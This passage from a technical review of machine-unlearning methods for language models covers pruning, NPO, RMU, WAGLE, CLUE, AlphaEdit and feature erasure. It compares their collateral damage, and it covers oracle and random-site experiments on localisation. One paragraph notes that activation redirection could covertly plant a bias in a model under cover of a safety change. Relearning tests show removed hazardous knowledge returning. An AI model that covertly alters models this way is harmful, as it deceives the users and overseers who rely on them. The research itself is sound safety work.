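Neuron A is the most active on code, so an engineer who mapped only the target would cut it first. But A is nearly as active on everything else, and removing it would probably damage the model in general, so B is the one to cut. C is 40 times as active on code as on other text, but it is barely active on either, so ε keeps its score low.

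To delete a neuron, Pochinkov and Schoots set its incoming and outgoing weights to zero. They cut 2% of the neurons at a time and measured activity again after each round, because other neurons may take over from those already removed. Their score is based on recording activity rather than perturbing neurons, as a surgeon does with electrical stimulation, and a very active neuron may have little influence on the output.

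In OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, deletions that lowered accuracy at predicting code by about 35% lowered accuracy on general text by 5%. Lowering code accuracy by 80% lowered general accuracy by 20%, so the first deletions were the most selective. Python was harder to separate from programming in general than programming was from ordinary text, which fits the pattern of collateral damage being concentrated in abilities close to the target. Deleting whole attention heads was less selective than deleting individual neurons.

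These models are now several generations old, and Pochinkov and Schoots skipped the relearning test because retraining was too expensive. Li and Subramani also found task-specific neurons in 2026, but their maps missed many of the neurons that individual examples relied on, as any score averaged over a whole dataset probably does. Many later methods still compare the two sets but retrain the chosen weights instead of deleting them.

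### What the retraining rewards

Most retraining methods look for weights θ that minimise

F(θ) + λR(θ)

R is the prediction error on the retain set, F is a quantity that falls as the model forgets, and λ sets the balance between them. When F is minimized by gradient ascent, the method is called gradient difference. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that the gradient ascent term tends to dominate the updates, so general performance still suffers.

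Gradient ascent causes collateral damage partly because it never stops rewarding further forgetting. It minimises log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a token of the text to be forgotten. Cutting p from 100% to 10% lowers log p by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01%. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of tokens the model has already forgotten, and each update can damage other capabilities.

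Weighted gradient ascent, from *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), corrects this by giving each token a weight:

F = average of p^α × log p over the tokens in the forget set

Training treats p^α as a constant at each step. If α is 1, the first of those two cuts counts a thousand times as much as the second. If α is 0, the method is plain gradient ascent. Small values of α cause stronger forgetting, while large ones may leave too much of the target in place.

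Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, slows down in a different way. Let p now be the probability of a whole answer, and p₀ its probability in the original model. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives the objective as

F = −(2/β) × log σ(−β log(p/p₀))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how soon the method eases off. At the start, p equals p₀ and NPO pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. With β at 1, the push is down to about 2% of that once the answer is a hundred times less likely than before.

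Because NPO measures progress relative to p₀, an answer that the model barely knew gets the same initial push as one it had memorised. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) calls this kind of problem reference model bias, and proposes SimNPO, which leaves out the original model:

F = −(2/β) × log σ(−(β/n) log p − γ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and γ is an adjustable offset. Without the division by n, a long answer would look almost forgotten before the removal began, because its total probability is tiny. For example, if a model gives every token a probability of 90%, a 100-token answer has a probability of about 0.003%.

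*Simplicity Prevails* found that models unlearned with NPO were more vulnerable to retraining on the shortest forgotten examples than on random ones, while models unlearned with SimNPO resisted both kinds of retraining. But *KUDA* (2026) found that on WMDP, both methods mainly stopped the model from producing the target answers and left its hazardous knowledge usable.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on activations rather than answers. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, describe a version that changes the feed-forward weights in one chosen layer and the two before it. In simplified form, training minimises

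‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + λ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

where h is the activation in the chosen layer, h₀ is the same activation in the original model, u is a fixed random direction and c is a length. On hazardous texts, the later layers receive something close to noise. On retain texts, they receive nearly what they did before. Every layer outside those three keeps its original weights, which may be why knowledge removed with RMU can return so quickly in relearning tests.

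None of these objectives requires a map. The engineer picks RMU's layers, but the two sets of examples alone determine what to remove and what to spare. The retain set protects only what it covers, and Wybitul and colleagues note that the training does nothing to protect adjacent knowledge.

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed an extreme case, weight divergence regularisation. It trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights, and it doesn't use the forget set. Anything the retain set doesn't cover is therefore at risk, including capabilities people want to keep.

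### Choosing which weights to retrain

An engineer can combine most of these objectives with a map by letting training change only some of the weights:

new weights = m × θ + (1 − m) × θ₀

The mask m is 1 for each weight that may change and 0 for each weight that must keep its original value θ₀. The methods below differ in how they set the mask.

**MemFlex.** Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, wanted to remove private facts about a person while keeping public ones. A model should forget where J. K. Rowling lives, for instance, but still name her best-known work. For each fact to forget, they replaced the correct answer with a random one and computed the gradient, which shows how training towards the wrong answer would change each weight. They averaged this over five random answers and did much the same for the facts to keep. MemFlex then retrains a module, such as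 one weight matrix, only if it meets both of these conditions:

- the forget gradient is large;
- the forget and retain gradients point in sufficiently different directions.

Suppose a module has two weights and a forget gradient of (3, 4). If its retain gradient is (6, 8), the two gradients point the same way, so a change that damages the private facts would also damage the public ones, and MemFlex does not edit the module. If the retain gradient is (4, −3), the gradients are at right angles and the module is a candidate for editing. Tian and colleagues report that MemFlex improved success by an average of about 8% over existing methods. On private facts it had the best balance but removed only a modest share of what it should have.

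**WAGLE.** Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, score individual weights. If g_f and g_r are the gradients of the forget and retain losses for a weight θ, the score is proportional to

θ·g_f − (1/γ)·g_r·g_f

The first term estimates how much the forget loss would change if the weight were zero. The second adjusts for the effect on the retain set, and γ sets the size of that adjustment. The mask covers the weights whose scores have the largest absolute values.

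On TOFU and WMDP, Jia and colleagues set γ to 10⁻⁶. A retain gradient of one millionth then counts as much as a weight of 1, and most weights in a language model are far smaller than 1. So the second term probably decides most of the ranking, and it is largest for weights that matter to both sets. Favoring these shared weights is nearly the opposite of selective pruning, which cuts neurons that matter to the target and little else. The method can still work because the retain loss guides how the shared weights change.

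The next table shows accuracy in Zephyr-7B with and without the mask.

| | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 63.9% | 44.0% | 58.2% |
| Gradient difference, all weights | 33.9% | 34.8% | 44.6% |
| Gradient difference, WAGLE mask | 32.2% | 30.4% | 55.3% |
| NPO, all weights | 33.2% | 29.4% | 37.5% |
| NPO, WAGLE mask | 30.2% | 29.2% | 50.3% |

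The mask preserved 11 to 13 points on MMLU without weakening the removal. On TOFU, Jia and colleagues also tried random masks. With NPO, average performance on what the model should keep was 62% with WAGLE's mask and 42% with a random one, while forgetting was almost equal. With gradient difference, the two masks differed by less than half a point on that average, and the model forgot only slightly more with WAGLE's. Masks based on ordinary pruning scores, which ignore the forget set, led to the least forgetting, and with NPO the model hardly forgot anything.

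A coarser approach is to train only selected layers. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) applied gradient difference, an unlearning method, to only the 75% of layers that scored highest on its own measure. Model utility was on average 4% higher than when every layer was retrained, and the removal ran about 1.9 times as fast.

**CLUE.** A mask like WAGLE's doesn't distinguish weights that serve only the target from weights that also serve what the model should retain. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses logic to separate them. It first finds two circuits, the sets of connected components that the model needs for the forget set and for the retain set. It then works out whether each part of a circuit needs all of its inputs (an AND gate) or any one of them (an OR gate).

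Suppose the forget circuit works if either A or B works, and the retain circuit needs both B and C. Stopping the forget circuit means switching off both A and B. A is safe to change and C should stay as it is, but B is a conflict because the retain circuit needs it. If the forget circuit had needed both A and B, switching off A alone would have stopped it without a conflict. In a real network, a program called a satisfiability solver looks for an assignment with as few conflicts as possible.

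Training then has two stages. The first changes only the components that serve the target, using the forget loss alone. The second changes the conflicting components, using both losses. Chen and colleagues call the components neurons, although a single "neuron" in their circuits can be a whole feed-forward block.

When the target was hazardous biology and the function to spare was judging the sentiment of a sentence, most of the neurons that served the target also served the other function. Only 3.9% of the neurons served the target alone, while 44.1% served both. The removal worked, cutting accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.5% to 28.7%. Accuracy on sentiment rose from 72.7% to 89.3% because the model was being trained on that task.

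Average accuracy on seven general tests fell from 62.4% to 45.7%. Guessing would score roughly 32% on those tests, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. WAGLE did slightly worse, at 42.6%, and retraining every weight with the same forget loss gave 38.2%. The map helped, but a retain set with one narrow task protected little beyond that task. When Chen and colleagues added more tasks, general accuracy rose and forgetting weakened.

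"Confined" is also a generous word for these removals. In the biology experiments, CLUE changed about 56% of the parameters and WAGLE about 90%.

### Edits that leave known facts alone

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for correcting facts in a model, with a mathematical guarantee that certain other facts will stay intact. An engineer can also use it to replace an unwanted answer with a harmless one.

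The method treats the last weight matrix W of a feed-forward block as a lookup table. When the model reads "the latest Olympic Games were held in", the earlier part of the block produces a list of numbers k, the key. Multiplying by W gives a value v that represents the answer:

Wk = v

To change a fact, the engineer adds a correction Δ to W so that its key gives a new value. To protect other facts, AlphaEdit collects their keys in a large matrix K₀ and replaces Δ with ΔP, where P is a projection that removes every direction the protected keys use. The result is

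(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The correction uses only directions in the null space of the protected keys, so those keys give exactly the same values as before, however large the correction is.

For example, let W = (2, 1) be a table with one row and two columns. The protected key is (1, 0), and the fact to remove has the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys give a value of 2. The smallest correction that makes the second key give 0 changes W to (0.8, −0.6), which also lowers the protected value to 0.8. AlphaEdit may change only the second number in W, because the protected key uses only the first. It sets W to (2, −1.5), so the unwanted fact gives 0 and the protected one still gives 2.

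A third fact, with the key (0.8, 0.6), is not on the protected list, and its value drops from 2.2 to 0.7. The guarantee covers only the listed facts, so an unlisted neighbour can still change.

In practice, Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia. Real keys have at least a small component in every direction, so AlphaEdit treats directions where these components are very small as free to edit. The protection is therefore approximate even for those 100,000 facts.

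After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B using the projection, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases. On questions about closely related subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the score fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. MEMIT, an older editing method, scored 51.6% on the same questions, so the projection does much less damage to related answers, but the damage is still considerable.

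Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results. Performance held for up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also harmed performance on general tasks and the model's refusal behaviour, neither of which appears in a list of facts. On newer models the advantage was uneven, which they trace to assumptions about how the network is built. If the method takes the key from the wrong place, its guarantee doesn't protect what it was meant to.

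Using AlphaEdit to remove dangerous knowledge raises two further problems. It needs the target as separate facts, and a capability such as designing an experiment may not break down that way. Replacing an answer also doesn't show that the old one is gone, and Xu and colleagues accept an edit as removal only to the extent that someone has tested for what remains. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found in *LACUNA* that AlphaEdit could not selectively remove facts similar in structure to those it should keep.

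### Removing learned features

A neuron often takes part in several unrelated functions, so deleting it, or retraining all of its weights, can be too crude. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that engineers train on the first one's activations, offers a finer unit. It rewrites an activation h as a sum:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. Nearly all the strengths are zero at any moment, and many features correspond to a recognisable subject. To switch off a feature, the engineer subtracts its term from the activation while the model runs. The weights stay the same, though, so anyone with a copy of the model can skip the subtraction.

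There are two ways to make the change permanent. *CRISP* (2025) picks features that are more active on the target text than on the retain text, then trains the model until it no longer activates them. This maps both the target and what to spare. PISCES, from *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), edits the weights directly. It uses the autoencoder to break down each feed-forward neuron's output weights, the list of numbers that the neuron adds to the residual stream:

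1. Find the features that represent the concept, such as Harry Potter.
2. Run every neuron's list through the autoencoder and select the lists that strongly activate those features.
3. Change the strengths of those features to negative values, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes.
4. Turn the result back into a list of numbers and write it over the old one.

Suppose a neuron's list has 3 parts "Harry Potter" and 2 parts "boarding school". PISCES might change the 3 to −1 and keep the 2. The neuron would still contribute to texts about boarding schools but would now slightly suppress Harry Potter, whereas pruning the neuron would have removed both contributions. PISCES maps only the target, and it preserves whatever the autoencoder separates from the target. If one feature covers both Harry Potter and fantasy novels in general, editing it will damage both. An autoencoder also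 reproduces its input imperfectly, so rewriting a list can lose information unrelated to the target.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* compared these methods on eight concepts, including baseball, gambling and uranium. The table shows accuracy on open-ended questions about the concept after removal, so lower is better.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| CRISP | 2.5% | 5.5% |
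| RMU | 8.2% | 4.8% |

Across the two models, removing features got rid of the answers about as well as RMU did. These scores cover only the target, so they can't show whether using features, the finer unit, preserved any nearby capabilities.

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured both the intended effect and the side effects of removing a direction that separates true answers from false ones. They found the direction with a simple classifier rather than an autoencoder, then trained Zephyr-7B to remove it from the model's activations on hazardous texts. Accuracy fell from 54.4% to 32.9% on WMDP and from 58.4% to 52.0% on MMLU. The score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, fell from 55.0% to 40.0%. Removing a random direction left TruthfulQA almost unchanged but lowered WMDP only to 50.2%. Training on hazardous texts to remove the truth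 direction therefore also made the model worse at telling truth from falsehood on ordinary questions.

### When redirection changes behaviour

Dang and colleagues found that RMU-style methods can also give a model new behaviour. Standard RMU moves activations on hazardous texts towards a random direction. They used a direction with a meaning instead, adding it to the original activation on those texts. One such direction ran from negative to positive sentiment. They then asked the model to judge negative sentences from an ordinary sentiment test. These are the results for Zephyr-7B:

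| | Negative sentences judged positive | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 13.3% | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Random direction | 16.8% | 25.4% | 55.8% |
| Negative-to-positive direction | 44.9% | 26.5% | 54.8% |

The last two models score almost the same on WMDP and MMLU, the usual tests for this kind of removal, but one of them misclassifies nearly half of negative sentences as positive. Anchoring the model's activations on Wikipedia text during training did not prevent this. In Mistral-7B, the same treatment raised this error rate from 3.7% to 32.5%.

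The side effect can also be beneficial. Steering towards the truth direction raised Zephyr's TruthfulQA score from 55.0% to 62.3%, compared with 55.9% for a random direction. But a developer could use the same technique to introduce a bias into a model while presenting the change as a safety measure.

The researchers deliberately chose the directions that produced the large shifts, so these results are weak evidence that ordinary RMU causes such shifts. Dang and colleagues also prove that a random direction is very unlikely to line up with any given concept. By their formula, in a model with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, the chance of an overlap above 0.1 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match) is less than one in 300 million. The more common risk with RMU is damage to neighbouring knowledge, as in Ataee and Triantafillou's tests.

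### The methods side by side

| Method | Unit that changes | What the engineer maps | Typical damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective pruning | Neuron | Target and functions to spare | General text prediction, increasingly as cuts go on |
| Weighted gradient ascent | All weights | Neither | Knowledge close to the target |
| NPO and SimNPO | All weights | Neither | Broad knowledge (NPO cost Zephyr 21 points on MMLU) |
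| RMU | Feed-forward weights in three layers | Neither | Adjacent subjects; new behaviour if the direction has a meaning |
| MemFlex | Module | Target and functions to spare | Some of the target survives |
| WAGLE | Single weight | Target and functions to spare, in one score | Moderate loss of broad knowledge |
| CLUE | Circuit component | Target and functions to spare, separately | Abilities outside a narrow retain set |
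| AlphaEdit | Directions in a feed-forward matrix | Target facts and a sample of facts to spare | Related facts; general tasks and refusals after thousands of edits |
| CRISP | Feature, through retraining | Target and functions to spare | Probably subjects that share a feature with the target |
| PISCES | Feature within a neuron's output weights | Target | Probably subjects that share a feature, and whatever the autoencoder reproduces badly |

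## Whether removal at the right site does less damage

Several of the methods above let training change only the weights that a map selects. The reasoning is that the unwanted knowledge sits in those weights, so leaving the others alone should protect everything else. But the map may select the wrong weights, and even a correct map may make no difference, because training can suppress the knowledge just as well by changing other weights.

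Two kinds of experiment help to tell these apart. A random-site control repeats the removal on randomly chosen components. It shows whether the map helped, but not why a map failed. (Surgeons can't run this control, because it would mean removing cortex at random.) In an oracle experiment, researchers plant knowledge in weights they choose, so they know the true site, and then compare removal there with removal at a random site. If removal at the true site works no better than removal at a random site, a more accurate map would not have helped.

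### Where a fact seems to be and where editing works

The doubt goes back to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether editing a fact works best in the layer where causal tracing places it. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with noise. ROME, a well-known editing method at the time, replaced facts by changing one feed-forward matrix, and its developers had used causal tracing to choose the layer.

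They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each one they added noise to the subject's name, which destroyed the answer, and then restored the clean feed-forward outputs in five adjacent layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that came back:

(p restored − p noised) / (p original − p noised)

In one of their examples, the model names Seattle as the city of the Space Needle with 92.3% probability, which falls to 0.1% after the noise is added. If restoring some layers raised the probability to 46%, the tracing effect for those layers would be about 0.5.

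They then used ROME to insert a false answer and measured how far its probability moved towards 100%. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

| Used to predict edit success | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These shares probably exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation may just be the difference between the last layer and the rest, leaving little for tracing to explain. But the high success rates are also hard to reconcile with the idea of a right site, because tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, and edits outside those layers still changed them.

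Hase and colleagues also tested erasing facts by lowering the probability of the correct answer, the variant most relevant to unlearning, and tracing was no more useful there. Across five versions of the editing task and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in results beyond what the choice of layer explained. It came closest to being useful in a task that trained the model to answer correctly despite the noise, which copies the conditions of tracing and has little practical use. The conclusion also held when they measured collateral loss by checking whether answers about similar subjects stayed the same.

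Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a given fact, and training happened to use some of them. Since every layer writes to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what another contributes. They edited short factual statements in two fairly small models and did not test whether the old facts could return.

### Giving the random site a fair chance

Wang and Veitch (2025) found in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that a random-site control can also mislead. They tried to make a model more truthful with an existing method that picks the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed direction to each head's output. The mapped heads did far better than 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like strong evidence for the map.

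Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed directions with trained ones. The random heads now often did as well as the mapped ones, and both came close to the result of training the output weights of all the heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, five each worked about as well on its own as training every head, and none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

The first comparison had favoured the mapped heads because the fixed directions came from the same activations that had been used to select them. In heads whose activations separated true from false poorly, the direction was mostly noise. The mapped heads still did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, so they may differ from other heads in some way, but they were no more effective at changing what the model wrote.

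This seems to conflict with the experiment by Bair and colleagues, in which deleting five mapped heads damaged mathematical ability far more than deleting five random ones. But deletion leaves nothing to adjust, so the ability survives if the deleted heads don't matter to it. Training can often produce the wanted behaviour by adjusting whichever components it is allowed to change. A map can therefore predict the effect of deleting components and still be a poor guide to which ones to retrain.

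### The case for mapping the mechanism

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make the best argument for localised retraining. They agree that maps like the one Hase and colleagues tested are poor guides, but attribute this to how researchers make the maps.

Suppose a model completes a sentence about which sport an athlete plays. Early feed-forward layers recognise the name and add information about the sport to the residual stream, a step that Guo and colleagues call fact lookup. Later components extract this information and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and similar methods rank components by their effect on the output, so they tend to select the extraction step. If an engineer disables extraction, the information is still in the stream, and the model may use it by another route when the question is in a different format. Disabling the lookup should keep the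 information out of the stream.

Guo and colleagues located the lookup in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes from three sports, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations after each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 or 8, so they chose the feed-forward parts of those layers as the site. The answers in CounterFact, a set of general facts, are too varied for such classifiers, so for that dataset they first found the components that write directly to the answer and then worked backwards to the feed-forward layers that supply those components.

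Next they retrained different sites in a model to make it forget which athletes play basketball. The traced, lookup and random sites all had the same number of parameters. The table shows accuracy after the removal.

| Site retrained | Basketball players, original format | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
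| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching, which estimates patching effects from gradients, shows the risk of relying on a map based on outputs. The removal looked perfect when tested in the original format, but the model still answered more than three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

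The advantage over using no map is much smaller. On MMLU, the model scored 1.8 points higher after removal at the lookup site than after removal across the whole model, but only 0.1 points higher than after removal at random components. Both lookup-site and whole-model removal left accuracy on the sports questions below 25%, the score expected from guessing among the four sports. This suggests that the model was avoiding the answer "basketball", which it could do without forgetting who plays which sport.

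Unlearning applied to random components caused hardly any forgetting. This supports the map less strongly than it first appears to, because Guo and colleagues reused the learning rate they had tuned for causal tracing, even though they found that the best rate depended heavily on the site. The random site may have needed a higher rate.

In a second task, Guo and colleagues assigned each of 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport, chosen at random. This task provides better evidence because a model can't learn the new sports by avoiding one word. Models retrained at the lookup site gave the new sport in multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than models retrained elsewhere.

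They also ran a relearning test on these edits, retraining the model on the correct sports of half the athletes and testing it on the other half. The model recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits at the lookup site. But in their appendix, they describe editing random components or the whole model as "competitive" with editing the lookup site on this test. So the result is good evidence against using causal tracing to choose where to edit, but only weak evidence that finding the lookup site is better than editing without localization.

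The relearning result also depends on this one task. When the target was a whole sport, every model recovered completely, because learning that half the forgotten athletes play basketball reveals that the rest do too. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%.

The lookup site is also large. It contained about 1.1 billion parameters in one CounterFact experiment, so the map identified a stage of processing rather than a compact store for particular facts.

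### Three maps against random choice

Lee and colleagues ran a stricter random-site control on value vectors, the lists of numbers that feed-forward neurons add to the residual stream. They ranked these vectors with three maps, then used NPO to retrain either the top 10% or a random 10%. The forget set was a tenth of TOFU's questions about fictitious authors.

The next table gives their two measures of the retain–forget trade-off. AUES covers the full range of removal strengths, and MU95 measures forgetting at a 5% loss of usefulness. Higher is better for both.

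| Site | Llama 3.1 8B: AUES | MU95 | OLMo 2 7B: AUES | MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Most active | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Randomly chosen sites ranked first in every column. On AUES in Llama, their lead over WAGLE was smaller than the variation between random draws, so that result is better treated as a tie. The OLMo results are clearer.

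WAGLE's poor results are surprising, because Jia and colleagues had found its mask much better than a random one when they used NPO on TOFU. This may be partly because Lee and colleagues applied WAGLE to whole value vectors, while Jia and colleagues designed it for single weights. But Lee and colleagues also ran it in its original form, retraining the 80% of weights with the highest scores, and it still did slightly worse than random on AUES (0.532 against 0.536) and clearly worse on MU95 (−13.54 against −11.40). In two other variations, with 5% of the vectors and with RMU, WAGLE beat random by 0.005 on AUES but did worse on MU95.

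A more likely reason is that Lee and colleagues compared the sites across many strengths of removal, whereas the earlier comparison looked at one result for each mask. They also adjusted the learning rate until each site had forgotten nearly everything. In the main comparison, the random site needed six times the rate that WAGLE's site did. The map may well have found vectors that forget quickly, but that doesn't mean they spare other knowledge. The difference in speed may also explain why the random components that Guo and colleagues retrained at a borrowed rate forgot so little.

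### When the map is right by construction

Losing to random choice could still mean that all three maps were bad. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge themselves:

1. They trained a model on the authors it should keep, allowing every weight to change. This model never saw the forget set, so it is the ideal result of a removal.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random as the target site and taught the model about the remaining authors by changing only those vectors.
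3. They removed this knowledge twice, once by retraining the target site and once by retraining a different random 10%.

They repeated this with five random seeds for each of four unlearning objectives in both models.

| Model | Objective | AUES: random site | True site | MU95: random site | True site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | −10.33 | −10.00 |
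| Llama | NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | −9.45 | −8.56 |
| Llama | DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | −13.26 | −13.60 |
| Llama | RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | −13.75 | −13.64 |
| OLMo | Weighted gradient ascent | 0.609 | 0.605 | −13.88 | −13.77 |
| OLMo | NPO | 0.638 | 0.639 | −14.19 | −14.33 |
| OLMo | DPO | 0.561 | 0.568 | −13.62 | −13.52 |
| OLMo | RMU | 0.437 | 0.439 | −12.95 | −13.62 |

The true site scored higher in nine of the 16 comparisons, close to the eight expected by chance. For AUES, Lee and colleagues tested each gap by randomly swapping the two sites' results at each strength and counting how often the swapped data produced a gap at least as large. They used a similar shuffling test for MU95. Every p-value was above 0.3.

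This does not prove that the sites are equal. Given the variation between seeds, five runs per site could reliably detect only an AUES gap of about 0.03 or larger. But the largest gap between the averages was 0.007, so any advantage of the true site in this setting is small. A repeat with invented personal records from another dataset gave 0.482 for the true site and 0.473 for the random one (p = 0.44).

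Lee and colleagues also considered whether the unlearning objectives were the problem. All of them specify the model's desired behavior or activations, but not its value vectors. So they trained the model to reproduce the ideal model's feed-forward outputs in every layer. Even then, changes at random sites in Llama reproduced those outputs about as closely as changes at the true site did.

As a simplified example, suppose neuron A responds to a question about an author the model is being trained to forget, and adds 3 to the score of the correct answer. Training can reduce A's contribution to 0, or it can leave A unchanged and make neuron B, which responds to the same question, contribute −3. The total is 0 either way. If B also responds to questions about other authors, training on the retain set can adjust other neurons to correct the resulting error.

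But the second model is less safe, because A still holds the answer and anyone who undoes the change to B gets it back. Both models would show the same trade-off between forgetting and retention. A relearning test might distinguish them, but Lee and colleagues did not run one.

### Personal data planted in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues ran such an experiment, using a test bed called LACUNA. They took 1,200 synthetic people from an existing dataset, with their email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network.

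They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of texts. A text about one of the people could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set, so the knowledge to remove went into a known 15% of the weights. With smaller groups, of 1% or 2% of the weights each, neither model memorised enough of the data to be useful.

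Boglioni and colleagues scored localisation precision by comparing how much a removal changed weights inside and outside the planted site. In its simplest form, the score is the probability that a random weight from inside changed more than a random weight from outside, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They measured change in several ways and used each removal method's best score.

AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored 0.50, and SimNPO scored between 0.51 and 0.52. The oracle, which could change only the planted weights, scored about 0.915 in the 1B model. That score confirms that the restriction worked, but it is not a finding about unlearning.

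The low scores are also weaker evidence against these methods than they seem. MemFlex selects whole modules, and the planted weights are scattered at random, so every module contains roughly the same share of them and no choice of modules could have raised its score much. These methods do not find scattered weights, but they might still find knowledge that normal training had concentrated in a few layers.

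The effects on behaviour are more informative. These are the results for forgetting email addresses:

| Model | Method | Forget set: tokens still correct | Retain set: tokens correct | Probability of retained answers | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 4.5% | +0.1 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 1.7% | −1.5 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 100% | −1.8 |
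| 1B | Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | 99.9% | −1.2 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | 1.5% | +0.2 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 1.6% | 100% | 0.0% | −1.5 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 9.8% | 100% | 100% | −28.8 |
| 7B | Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | 99.9% | −1.5 |

In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points across the four kinds of personal data, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5. In the 1B model, the oracle also lowered the score less for all four kinds, but the difference was at most 1.8 points.

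MemFlex made the 7B model forget about as much as the oracle did and kept general ability about as well, even though its changes were no more precise than chance. However, it left the model giving very little probability to the correct answers about the retained personal data, though the model still ranked the correct tokens first. The oracle left that probability almost intact.

The other three tests of general ability, HellaSwag and the two ARC science tests, are too small to support fine distinctions. Their reported changes all come in steps of two points, which suggests about 50 questions per test. In the 1B model, for example, the oracle lost 10 points on the easier ARC test after forgetting birth cities, while SimNPO gained 2, a difference of only six questions. In the 7B model, the oracle did better than SimNPO on all three tests for every kind of data.

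The retain set could also have been harder to protect. Boglioni and colleagues always paired different kinds of data, so a model forgetting email addresses had to keep some other kind of detail. In early trials, some methods forgot poorly when the forget and retain sets contained the same kind of data. Forgetting one person's email address while keeping another's would be a better test of damage to neighbouring knowledge.

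For the relearning test, the researchers briefly trained each model on personal data it had memorised that belonged to neither set. They then asked for each of 100 forgotten details up to 200 times and counted how many people's data appeared at least once. Models treated with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked a large share of the email addresses, SimNPO models leaked some, and the oracle models leaked the least.

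The advantage did not extend to phone and licence numbers, for which SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle. The 7B model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex, although the precision of MemFlex's changes was again no better than chance. Some details that leaked after the oracle removal also leaked after SimNPO, so they may be hard to remove by any method.

### How both results can be true

Lee and colleagues found that targeting the true site made no difference, while Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting makes removal more robust. The two experiments also differ in other ways.

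| | Lee and colleagues | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Planted site | 10% of value vectors | 15% of individual weights |
| Location of the retained facts | All weights, including the planted site | A separate 15% |
| Same algorithm at every site | Yes | No |
| Random-site control | Yes | No |
| Comparison at equal forgetting | Yes | No |
| Relearning test | No | Yes |

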